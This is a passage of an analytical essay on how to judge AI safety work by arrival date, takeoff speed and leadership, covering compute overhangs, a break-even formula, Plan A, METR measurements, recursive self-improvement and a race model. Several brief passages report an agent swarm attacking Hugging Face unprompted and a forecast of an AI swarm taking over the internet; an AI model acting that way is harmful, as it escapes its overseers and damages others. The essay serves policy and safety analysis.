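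In 2023, Christiano estimated the effect for language-model agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. Billions of dollars were going into larger models at the time, and far less into agents. If agents mattered for performance, small investments in them could later produce a large jump. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He thought the slowdown could be anywhere from zero to nine-tenths of a day. Even at the top of that range, AGI arrives slightly sooner, so the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is more valuable than an earlier one. Christiano thinks it is at least twice as valuable.

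The same reasoning applies to chips. Speeding up every kind of progress by a day must bring the end a full day closer, so the average amount of time given back across all kinds of progress is zero. If better software gives some time back, something else must take time away, and Christiano thinks more and better computing hardware does. Buying existing chips uses up an overhang, while building new factories prepares the next one. Anyone who favours an early AGI because spare computing power is dangerous therefore has a strong reason not to add to the supply. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post from February 2024, makes this objection to Altman.

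The pace of hardware growth can also change. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* pointed out that chip production relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow it for everyone. He thought limits on chip production looked easier to coordinate than limits on software. If he is right, people could delay AGI without building up a large hardware overhang, which would remove one of the two reasons to hurry.

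The other reason is that coordination would have been easier in 2023, when there were only a handful of frontier companies, all Western, and most acknowledged the danger. Training took so much computing power that everybody could see who was doing it. Waiting would bring in more companies, more countries and perhaps less scrupulous people. But the paper admits that developers might also become more careful as understanding of the risk spreads. And the favorable conditions would help only if somebody used them to reach an agreement. Three years later, the companies were still calling for someone to slow the race, and the AI Futures Project's plan for doing so has to cover the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

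The most damaging reply is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. One commenter wrote that its speed is mostly "a function of the technology, not company choices". OpenAI can bring AGI somewhat closer, but it cannot ensure that the takeoff is slow. Someone responding to the comment conceded this, but argued that important companies would probably act as though they had the choice. The commenter still favoured speeding up, after weighing a world where alignment is hard against one where overhangs matter a lot. That position is coherent, but a safety team that acts on it certainly loses time early on, and gains time later only if the overhang argument is right.

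### Learning from powerful systems

Even if a quick start does slow the finish, it helps only if the extra late time is more useful than the early time it replaced. The LessWrong post gives three reasons to think it is. Researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments tend to regulate what they can already see. Ordinary people learn to live with AI by using it, and a longer takeoff gives them more chances to do so.

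These reasons do not apply to research that must be done in sequence, such as the 25-year lines of work in Soares's example. The forum post about Altman's claim added that some research never needed powerful systems. Work on the inner workings of models had mostly used small ones, some of which would run on a laptop. Its author leaned towards thinking that founding OpenAI had been good but that speeding AI up in 2023 was bad, because language models had become capable enough for useful experiments and takeoff had in effect begun. On his view, speeding AI up early and holding it back later serve the same aim, and an action that lengthens late time in one year can shorten it if taken a few years later.

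The argument also depends on the recommended path being survivable, which the authors say is the part they understand least. They give two main reasons for hope. The leading developers might agree to slow down when a test reveals a dangerous ability, early enough to solve alignment or arrange a longer pause. AI might do much of the alignment research, because building a good research assistant should be much easier than solving alignment, and checking research is easier than doing it. The assistant might need only narrow abilities, which would make it less dangerous. Language models may also be easier to align than the game-playing systems that researchers once expected to lead to AGI, because they start with a lot of knowledge about what people want.

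One reader objected that checking gets much harder when the system is smarter than the people checking it. Kokotajlo, like MIRI, doubts that tests would reveal every serious failure. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he also said he expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. If he is right, an early start that lengthens takeoff from three months to six would satisfy the criterion but probably still leave too little time for this.

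Altman's essay relies on developers showing restraint near the end. In a passage quoted in a forum post by Nikola Jurkovic, OpenAI says that AI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that the final stages will probably be fast even if the transition starts slowly. It adds that developers may need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". OpenAI has since claimed to have built an automated research intern, so the situation it described is no longer remote. The early start was meant to make such coordination easier, but cannot replace it.

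### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The project's announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. A deal between the United States and China adds a decade, most of it late in AI development.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries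 raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when the models are about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers then use these systems to work on alignment, in secure data centres and under constant watch, before anyone goes further.

The plan calls for a decade-long pause rather than the longest possible delay. Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years, as a reason to expect a long-running agreement to collapse. A country might also use the untraced 1.5% of chips to develop superintelligence in secret, which the planners think would take somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let smaller and smaller computers train dangerous systems. If alignment is still unsolved after the decade, the pause can continue.

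Restraint also creates an overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software from about 2030 while the stock of computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, the growth by 2033 would make an explosion about 25 times faster, and the growth by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster.

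| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | less than a day |

Different measures of takeoff lead to opposite conclusions here. If the deal starts in 2030 and breaks down in 2033, people have had three years and two weeks of late time instead of one year. They have gained time to study powerful systems, but the final two weeks are too short for a government to notice what is happening and act. Someone who values late time for research could call even this failed deal a success, while someone who values it for the chance to intervene at the end would call it a disaster. A safety team that says it wants a slower takeoff has to decide whether it wants more time for research or more time to intervene at the end.

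The AI Futures Project knows about the problem and proposes making progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed by prior agreement. To make that threat credible, most American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of China, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. Forethought doubts that either side could detect cheating and destroy the hardware within days, and doubts even more that either would want to. If the United States cheated, China could strike, after which both countries would lose their data centres and much of their industry, or it could join the race and keep them. Both options are bad, but the heavy losses from a strike would be immediate.

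Forethought tentatively suggests the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. If this proves to be a mistake, they can build more data centres later, whereas data centres that people depend on are hard to get rid of. But improved software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Extra computing power may also be a safer way to make AI stronger than better software, because it lets developers run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. How much the overhang matters also depends on the initial risk. Making an uncontrolled takeoff faster changes little if it is already 99% likely to kill everyone. But if the risk was 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

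Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Those odds leave room for other approaches, but the plan does suggest work that would suit a safety team judged by takeoff speed. Rodriguez and Cox list useful projects, including devices to verify what a data centre is doing, tools for inspecting it without exposing private data, and kits that restrict existing chips to running models instead of training them. None of these makes a model more capable, and each could help to delay the end of the takeoff without changing when it starts.

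### Published tests of what AI can do

Published evaluations are a harder case because they may speed AI up and also give people a reason to slow it down. An evaluation here is a set of tasks that shows what a model can do. In 2023, at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), Christiano defended publishing evaluations. He wanted the group to share its tasks and its account of each model's strengths and weaknesses as well as scores, and even small improvements to agents when it could not separate these from the results.

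He expected better information to make developers more careful. A company that underestimates its model may spend too little on security, or assume that the model cannot distinguish a test from real use. He also thought that evidence of dangerous abilities would drive much of the political response, unless some disaster did so first. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefit of sharing was five to ten times the harm from the faster progress it might cause.

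The downside looked small to him partly because of the overhang argument, since money that arrives earlier leaves less room for a sudden increase later. He also noted that the people pushing AI forward were already pushing hard and knew their models well, so publication would mostly inform outsiders. He doubted that making any one idea public mattered much. He says that several people independently found chain-of-thought prompting, Conjecture's example, within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the trick did not yet work very well. If so, publishing a method may often matter less than having a model good enough to use it.

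Habryka thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but he disputed Christiano's claim that better agents are good for safety. Christiano liked agents because they break a task into steps that people can read and check. Habryka expected companies to train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would reward results and make the reasoning harder to follow. Others pointed out that better public understanding could justify publishing even if Habryka was right about agents. One of them worried that companies would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task without naming the model. The first report from ARC Evals did something similar by giving the number of agents that completed each task.

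METR's later work has sharpened the dispute. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, the time horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. A contributor to METR's tasks argues in *Measuring is not enough anymore* that work of this kind is "both predicting and causing" the rise. The contributor compares it to Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which chip makers came to treat as a pace they had to match. Measurement can have this effect even if AI companies don't train on METR's tasks, as long as they see the curve and invest enough to keep up with it. The contributor thinks that this increases the risk of extinction overall, but is unsure.

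Later figures fit that explanation only in part. METR (2026) reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the time-horizon paper came out. The published curve, which doubles every seven months, would have given about 2.4 times. Companies that only kept pace with the curve would have produced the smaller figure, so either they were trying to beat it or, more probably, other things were driving them. METR (2026) also warns that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are, which weakens any argument that rests on the curve's exact slope.

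A separate forum exchange, in which neither side offered measurements, concerned METR's influence on people. One participant argued that safety researchers had sped AI up in earlier years because hardly anyone else took AGI seriously, but that one more safety researcher should make much less difference now that most of the field does. Another replied that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that those who think for themselves about where AI is going still show everyone else what to build next. This second participant thought Barnes underestimated how much METR contributes in this way.

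If evaluations attract investment, their effect on late time depends on the year. Christiano's defence applies when spending still has room to grow, because earlier investment then makes a later jump smaller. He was already doubtful about acceleration in general in 2023, because society had begun to adapt and companies were on course to grow enormously anyway. By 2026, speeding AI up by a month may shorten late time by a month. Each new result may also bring less benefit than before, since he expected dangerous abilities to become obvious to everyone in the longer run. But an agreement like Plan A needs governments to believe they are losing control, and a published test can convince them before an accident does. To justify speeding AI up by a week, an evaluation now has to do more to convince governments than it would have in 2023.

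## How much early time is worth against late time

The same work can reduce early time and add late time, and people who judge it by arrival date then disagree with people who judge it by takeoff speed. In a 2023 exchange with Conjecture, Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring its arrival forward by only half a year. People would lose a year of early time and gain half a year of late time. He wrote that the loss and the gain cancel if a late year is worth twice as much as an early one.

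### The break-even weight

Suppose AI would have become nearly dangerous in January 2030 and dangerous in January 2033. With the improvement, it becomes nearly dangerous in January 2029 and dangerous in July 2032. The early period is a year shorter, the late period grows from 36 months to 42, and dangerous AI arrives six months sooner.

Call the early time lost a and the shift in arrival s, both in years. Let w be the late-time weight, the number of early years that one late year is worth. The late time gained is a − s, and the net value of the speed-up, counted in early years, is

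−a + w(a − s).

This is zero when w = a/(a − s). In Christiano's example a is 1 and s is 0.5, so the break-even weight is 2.

| Shift in arrival per year of early time lost (s/a) | Late time gained | Break-even w | Net value if w = 2 | Net value if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 months | 1.33 | +0.5 | +6.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 4 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | None | None | −1 | −1 |

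Judging by arrival date is equivalent to setting w = 1, so that every year counts the same and the net value is −s. As w grows, the early time lost matters less, and the result approaches judging by takeoff speed, which counts only the late time gained. In Christiano's example, AI comes six months sooner but there are six more months of late time, so the work is harmful by the first criterion and helpful by the second. Anyone who gives weight to both criteria needs a value for w.

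The invented safety team in the first section brought arrival forward by three months and added two months of late time. If late time ends when transformative AI arrives, it must have begun five months sooner, so a is 5 and s is 3. That team did good if a late month is worth more than two and a half early ones.

The formula gives the result in early years but does not give the value of one. In another exchange, Christiano guessed that a year of acceleration reduces the probability of survival by less than 1%. In the example built on Soares's 25-year lines of research, with a 4% chance of AGI each year, the reduction would be about 4 percentage points. Two people who agree on a, s and w can therefore still differ severalfold about how much is at stake.

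### How much of the time comes back

Christiano puts s below a because better-looking AI speeds up some inputs more than others. Investors raise spending gradually, chips improve at their own pace, newcomers need years of training, and companies take time to build products. Impressive results can speed up all of these, but a result that arrives a year early does not bring each of them forward by a year.

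He gave an example similar to his one about training GPT-4 in 2012. If somebody had built OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level in 2018, so a ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years.

A one-off gain on a steady exponential curve, by contrast, moves every later date by the same amount. Then s equals a, no late time is regained, and no weight can make the speed-up worthwhile. So it matters a great deal whether AI progress slows down after a large advance.

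AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, had looked for such a slowdown, and one of its researchers described the work in the same exchange. The group compared two crude models. In the first, an underlying trend depends only on time, and each new technology lands somewhat above or below it, so a big advance is luck and doesn't change when later levels are reached. In the second, advances of random size arrive at random times and add up, so a big advance means every later level is reached sooner. The group saw no sign that a large advance changed the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which fits the second model and puts s close to a.

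The check was preliminary and unpublished, and it used a small, probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends in it were roughly exponential, so it may not apply to a technology whose growth is about to flatten. The researcher's best guess was that Christiano was right. He thought the truth was probably closer to a third model, in which advances come from a limited stock, so each one leaves fewer to find. The check is a reason to doubt the figure of one half, but it is too weak to justify raising it to one.

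The value of the returned time also depends on when it comes back. Christiano's calculation works only if the whole half year comes back in late time. If three months of it come back while AI is still far from dangerous, each of those months is worth no more than a month of the early time lost, and the break-even weight rises from 2 to 3. If all of it comes back early, no weight is high enough. Christiano thought the time lost to techniques such as RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting would come back especially quickly, because these techniques are fairly obvious and need no long preparation. But if a competitor would have found such a technique within a year, and late time was still five years off, the discovery may not have changed when late time starts or ends.

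Automation could shrink the returned time as well. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that AI able to do all of an AI company's research might speed up software progress tenfold. He thought this could happen just as extremely dangerous abilities emerged and existing alignment methods stopped working. Improvements that would take half a year to find at today's pace would then take about 18 days. A safety team that had used up those improvements in advance would get back only 18 days of late time for the year of early time it lost. Late time would have to be worth about 20 times as much as early time to make up for that loss. Chips would be different, because faster software research would not make factories ten times faster to build.

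Davidson did not treat the tenfold figure as a forecast. He thought the strongest objection was that new algorithms need large experiments, which take weeks or months of computing no matter how many AI researchers there are. He also gave an example of how progress could speed up despite diminishing returns. Suppose one AI researcher needs three months to write three papers, which together let the same hardware run two researchers instead of one. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish it in two months, and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows.

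All of this concerns technical work. Slowdowns imposed by governments may work differently, according to *Slowing AI*, a short forum post on "crunch time". It argues that gaining time now mostly doesn't reduce the time people can gain later, because a policy that slows dangerous AI makes similar policies more likely. A year gained by law would then take away no late time and might even add some. The post's main exception is a leading company that uses up its lead early and has none left near the end.

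### What a late year can buy

Christiano expects safety research to become much more useful near the end, and investment in safety to grow as the risk becomes immediate. Investment in capabilities grows too, but s already includes that. He thought most of the safety community's work was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he acknowledged that the average gap was smaller.

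A few good early projects can greatly narrow the average gap in value between early and late work. Suppose nine tenths of early work is worth a tenth as much as late work, and the rest is worth just as much. Early work is then worth 19% as much as late work on average, so w is about 5. If the best tenth is instead worth four times as much as late work, because everything later builds on it, the average rises to 49% and w falls to about 2. Someone who thinks most early research was nearly useless can therefore still end up at Christiano's break-even point.

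Advocates of a slow takeoff count on late time to bring stronger models and readier governments. *Slowing AI* adds that late time lets a company pay the "alignment tax", the extra time and money needed to make a particular system safe, which it can do only once that system exists. The post concludes that, roughly speaking, late time is more valuable, though how much more is unclear even for a single goal. It also says that many of these advantages depend on people realising that they are near the end, so a late year may be little better than an early one if nobody notices.

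Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a more extreme view of the early years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". This implies a very high w, at least for alignment research. It is also a convenient view for someone whose company spent those years building larger models, and it leaves out everything people could have done with the time besides experiments.

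Soares's sequential research is one such use, and the growth of the field is another. Suppose the number of safety researchers doubles every two years regardless of what AI can do, reaches 1,000 when late time begins, and then stays constant. If late time lasts three years, they do 3,000 person-years of work in it. In Christiano's example, late time begins a year sooner, with only about 707 researchers, and lasts three and a half years, which gives about 2,475 person-years. The extra six months do not make up for the smaller field. But if researchers join because AI has become impressive, late time begins with 1,000 of them either way, and the extra six months raise the total to 3,500 person-years.

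Christiano found that many people at OpenAI thought safety researchers had achieved very little in the previous ten years, and that alignment would advance mainly because better AI attracted interest and money. He thought this was largely wrong, because the safety community had been growing independently of that interest. Yet early acceleration also let developers reach a given level of AI while it was still expensive to scale up, and he guessed that this benefit outweighed all the extra direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed around 2017. When a reader asked how he could hold both views, he answered that acceleration had other, even larger downsides, including less time for the safety community to grow.

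AI that helps with research could raise w further. If it speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, a late month contains proportionally more of both, and the 18 days in the example based on Davidson's talk could be as useful as half a year today. That requires companies to use AI for safety on a large enough scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing power on safety in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. The higher share for AI-driven research is encouraging, but computing power is a poor measure of safety work, which may depend more on people's judgement than on experiments.

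### Why the answer changes with the calendar

Christiano thought w varied across early years. He regarded time in 2023 as much more valuable than time in "the old days", and time near the end as more valuable still. If a late year has a fixed value of 2 and half of any lost time comes back as late time, losing a year always brings a gain worth 1. If a year in 2010 was worth 0.2, losing it had a net value of +0.8. Losing a year worth 1 breaks even, and losing a year already worth 2 has a net value of −1.

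The returned time also shrinks as the end approaches, because there are fewer years left in which spending and chip production can fall behind their usual pace. In 2023, Christiano guessed that faster progress had gone from good to bad around GPT-3. Conjecture said it fully agreed that there had been a switch but placed it at GPT-2, released in 2019, or a similar event that made large language models the dominant approach. The two dates are about a year apart, so most of the disputed work falls on the same side of both.

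Their reasons differ more. Conjecture thinks the present approach was a historical accident and one of the worse ones for safety. Researchers might instead have built AI from explicit symbols, or split problems among many small networks. Conjecture accepts that some alternatives would have been worse still, such as systems trained purely by trial and error without language. On this view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 did harm by showing everyone what to build, and the formula leaves out that harm because it compares earlier and later versions of the same technology.

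Christiano was not very sure of his date. He thought it fairly likely that he would later call his verdict on 2023 wrong, if really good safety work turned out to need systems that didn't yet exist. In the exchange about OpenAI, he leaned toward an earlier date, saying that the arguments for acceleration had been more plausible before GPT-3 but were probably wrong even then. The switch point is best read as the middle of a wide range, from before 2020 to after 2023.

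### Whether late time has begun

Davidson suggested three early signs that AI is speeding up its own development: faster software progress, AI that completes difficult research tasks alone, and measured gains in researchers' productivity. By late 2026 there is evidence on all three, most of it from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic has since rated its own research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under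 close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

A model can do a lot of the work without making the whole process much faster. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November, METR published a deeper investigation, using internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, relays METR's main estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

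Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, as saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR thinks that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further.

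*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), studies a more demanding condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. This requires the product of three effects to be greater than 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

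They put the first link at about 1, since algorithms and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second link must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

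Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the reported speedup works out at about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to work roughly ten times as fast after those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that research speeds up less than the engineers do, because labour is only one part of it.

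They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. The latest few of the 16 points could show a much larger gain than the average. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding is compatible with theirs, because progress can double in speed while still depending on yearly growth in chips and staff, and it would then slow down if that growth stopped.

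Neither result settles whether late time has begun, because that depends on how dangerous AI is rather than how fast it is progressing. Amodei points to the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's forecast, but it follows an actual failure of control, which nobody could point to in 2023.

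Late time has probably begun, because the things that make it valuable are already present. Researchers can now study models that deceive and attack, AI does a good part of the research, and governments have begun to react. An even more valuable period may still lie ahead. If late time is dated from the first AI that can build its successor alone, it has not started, but the presence of what makes late time valuable is a better test for choosing w.

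### Speed-ups from now on

Once late time has begun, a safety team can no longer give up early time to gain late time. If its work brings arrival forward by three months, those months come out of late time, so the work is harmful by both criteria. The amount of harm still depends on the criterion, because with w = 3, three late months are worth nine early ones. The two criteria also still give different verdicts on work done years ago, when the trade was possible.

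Uncertainty about the date makes little difference to this. In Christiano's example, the speed-up loses a year now and returns half a year later. If late time has not begun and w is 3, the lost year is worth 1 and the returned half year is worth 1.5, for a net value of +0.5. If late time has begun, the lost year is worth 3 and the returned half year is still worth 1.5, for a net value of −1.5. The speed-up therefore has negative expected value for anyone who thinks there is more than a 25% chance that late time has begun. With w = 10 the threshold rises to 44%, and it stays below 50% however large w is.

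An overhang argument can still apply within late time if the last few months are worth far more than the present ones. Using up an easy improvement now might slow progress in those final months, when people most need the time. But little late time remains in which to regain the time lost now, and AI researchers may quickly use up the remaining easy improvements whatever a safety team does.

Amodei wants to slow down instead. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and proposes a legal speed limit to keep AI from building its successors without people, though he still opposes a halt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces his announcement that Anthropic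 had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also reports that he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help develop later ones.

For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which would just reach the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

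Even these totals are upper limits, because people and older models can continue capabilities research during each wait. But Anthropic exempts safety work from the rule, so it can use its newest model for alignment work for two weeks before using it to build anything stronger.

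## Judging by who leads

A company that waits 14 days before using a new model to build a stronger one keeps its lead only if its rivals are more than 14 days behind or also wait. People who judge safety teams by who leads care most about the size of that lead. They approve of work that puts or keeps the more cautious developers ahead, even if it brings transformative AI closer or shortens the takeoff. They expect the outcome to depend on who builds the first dangerous systems and how rushed that developer is.

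The criterion covers who is in front, how long the lead is, and how many others are close behind. A single piece of work can affect each differently. Suppose a careful company is nine months ahead of one rival and a year ahead of five more, then publishes a technique that brings all six to within three months. The company is still in front, but its lead has shrunk by two thirds and it now has six close competitors instead of none.

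### What a lead can buy

Suppose a company has trained a model that might be dangerous, and testing and fixing it properly would take five months. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the company can finish the work and still release first. If the rival is one month behind, the company finishes only a fifth of the work before the rival has an equally capable model. The company can keep testing, but after that, safety also depends on what the rival does.

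The value of a month of lead therefore depends on how long the lead is and how the company would use it. The hypothetical safety team in the first section cut the most careful developer's lead from six months to five, which would still leave time for all the tests. A cut from five months to four would leave a fifth of them undone. Neither cut matters if the company would have spent the time on a larger model.

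Leads can also shrink or grow as AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival and builds a model that doubles the pace of its research. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the rival builds the same thing six months later and stays six months behind. If the leader sells the model immediately, both companies work twice as fast, and the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's current position. A safety team that makes a research assistant trustworthy enough to sell could therefore halve its own company's lead.

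Stein-Perlman warned in 2023 against slowing the safer companies more than the rest. He granted that a safer company can still cause a catastrophe, but thought it more likely to slow down near the end, to bear the alignment tax on its most dangerous models and to release them cautiously. *Slowing AI* points out that a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up. If the leader is six months ahead when a six-month ban begins, its lead could be gone when the ban ends. Someone who judges by who leads would count that as half a year lost, even though the ban might count as half a year gained when judged by arrival date. More expensive computing power would slow all companies about equally, while a slower spread of ideas would mostly slow those behind.

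A company near the front can also influence what others do. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) describes the hope behind it as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and say the frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI had the stronger model in 2023, so a company apparently does not need to have the best model to set a norm, though it probably has to be close enough for the others to take it seriously.

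### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

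Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety, so a weak team can win by skimping when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its gap Δ over the second team:

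s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The second team could overtake the leader only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to cut safety and overtake. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's AI is then safe with a probability of only 30% if e = 1, or 60% if e = 0.5.

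The paper also solves the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's. With e = 1 and µ = 4, its formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the best team's average lead over the second shrinks, from 1.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five. More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

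Surprisingly, information increases risk in this table. A leader that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions to stay in front, while a leader that doesn't know has less reason to. When skill matters little and enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Companies now test one another's models within days of release, so the bottom row is a better description.

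This result counts against the published evaluations that Christiano defended, but the model leaves out the extra care he hoped for, because its teams already know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. Real companies don't, so the result is a stronger reason to worry about publishing who is ahead than about publishing what could go wrong. Secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, and that trust could reduce the risk a lot. If the five teams in the bottom row cared half as much about beating one another, the risk would fall from 45% to 27%.

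All the teams in the model have the same values, and the winner takes precautions only when it is far enough ahead to slow down and still win. The model therefore supports a long lead for whoever is in front, but gives no reason to favour any particular company. It also assumes that precautions slow a team down, which is not true of a technique such as RLHF.

### Anthropic's case for the frontier

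Anthropic's argument for building the most capable models starts from the needs of safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why small models are not enough. The worst problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles. Researchers also need to know how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them.

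Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models involves a difficult trade-off, because it can speed up the dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish work that only made models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up some of its lead, although it was then a small company with no large business to protect. The delay did not stop the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

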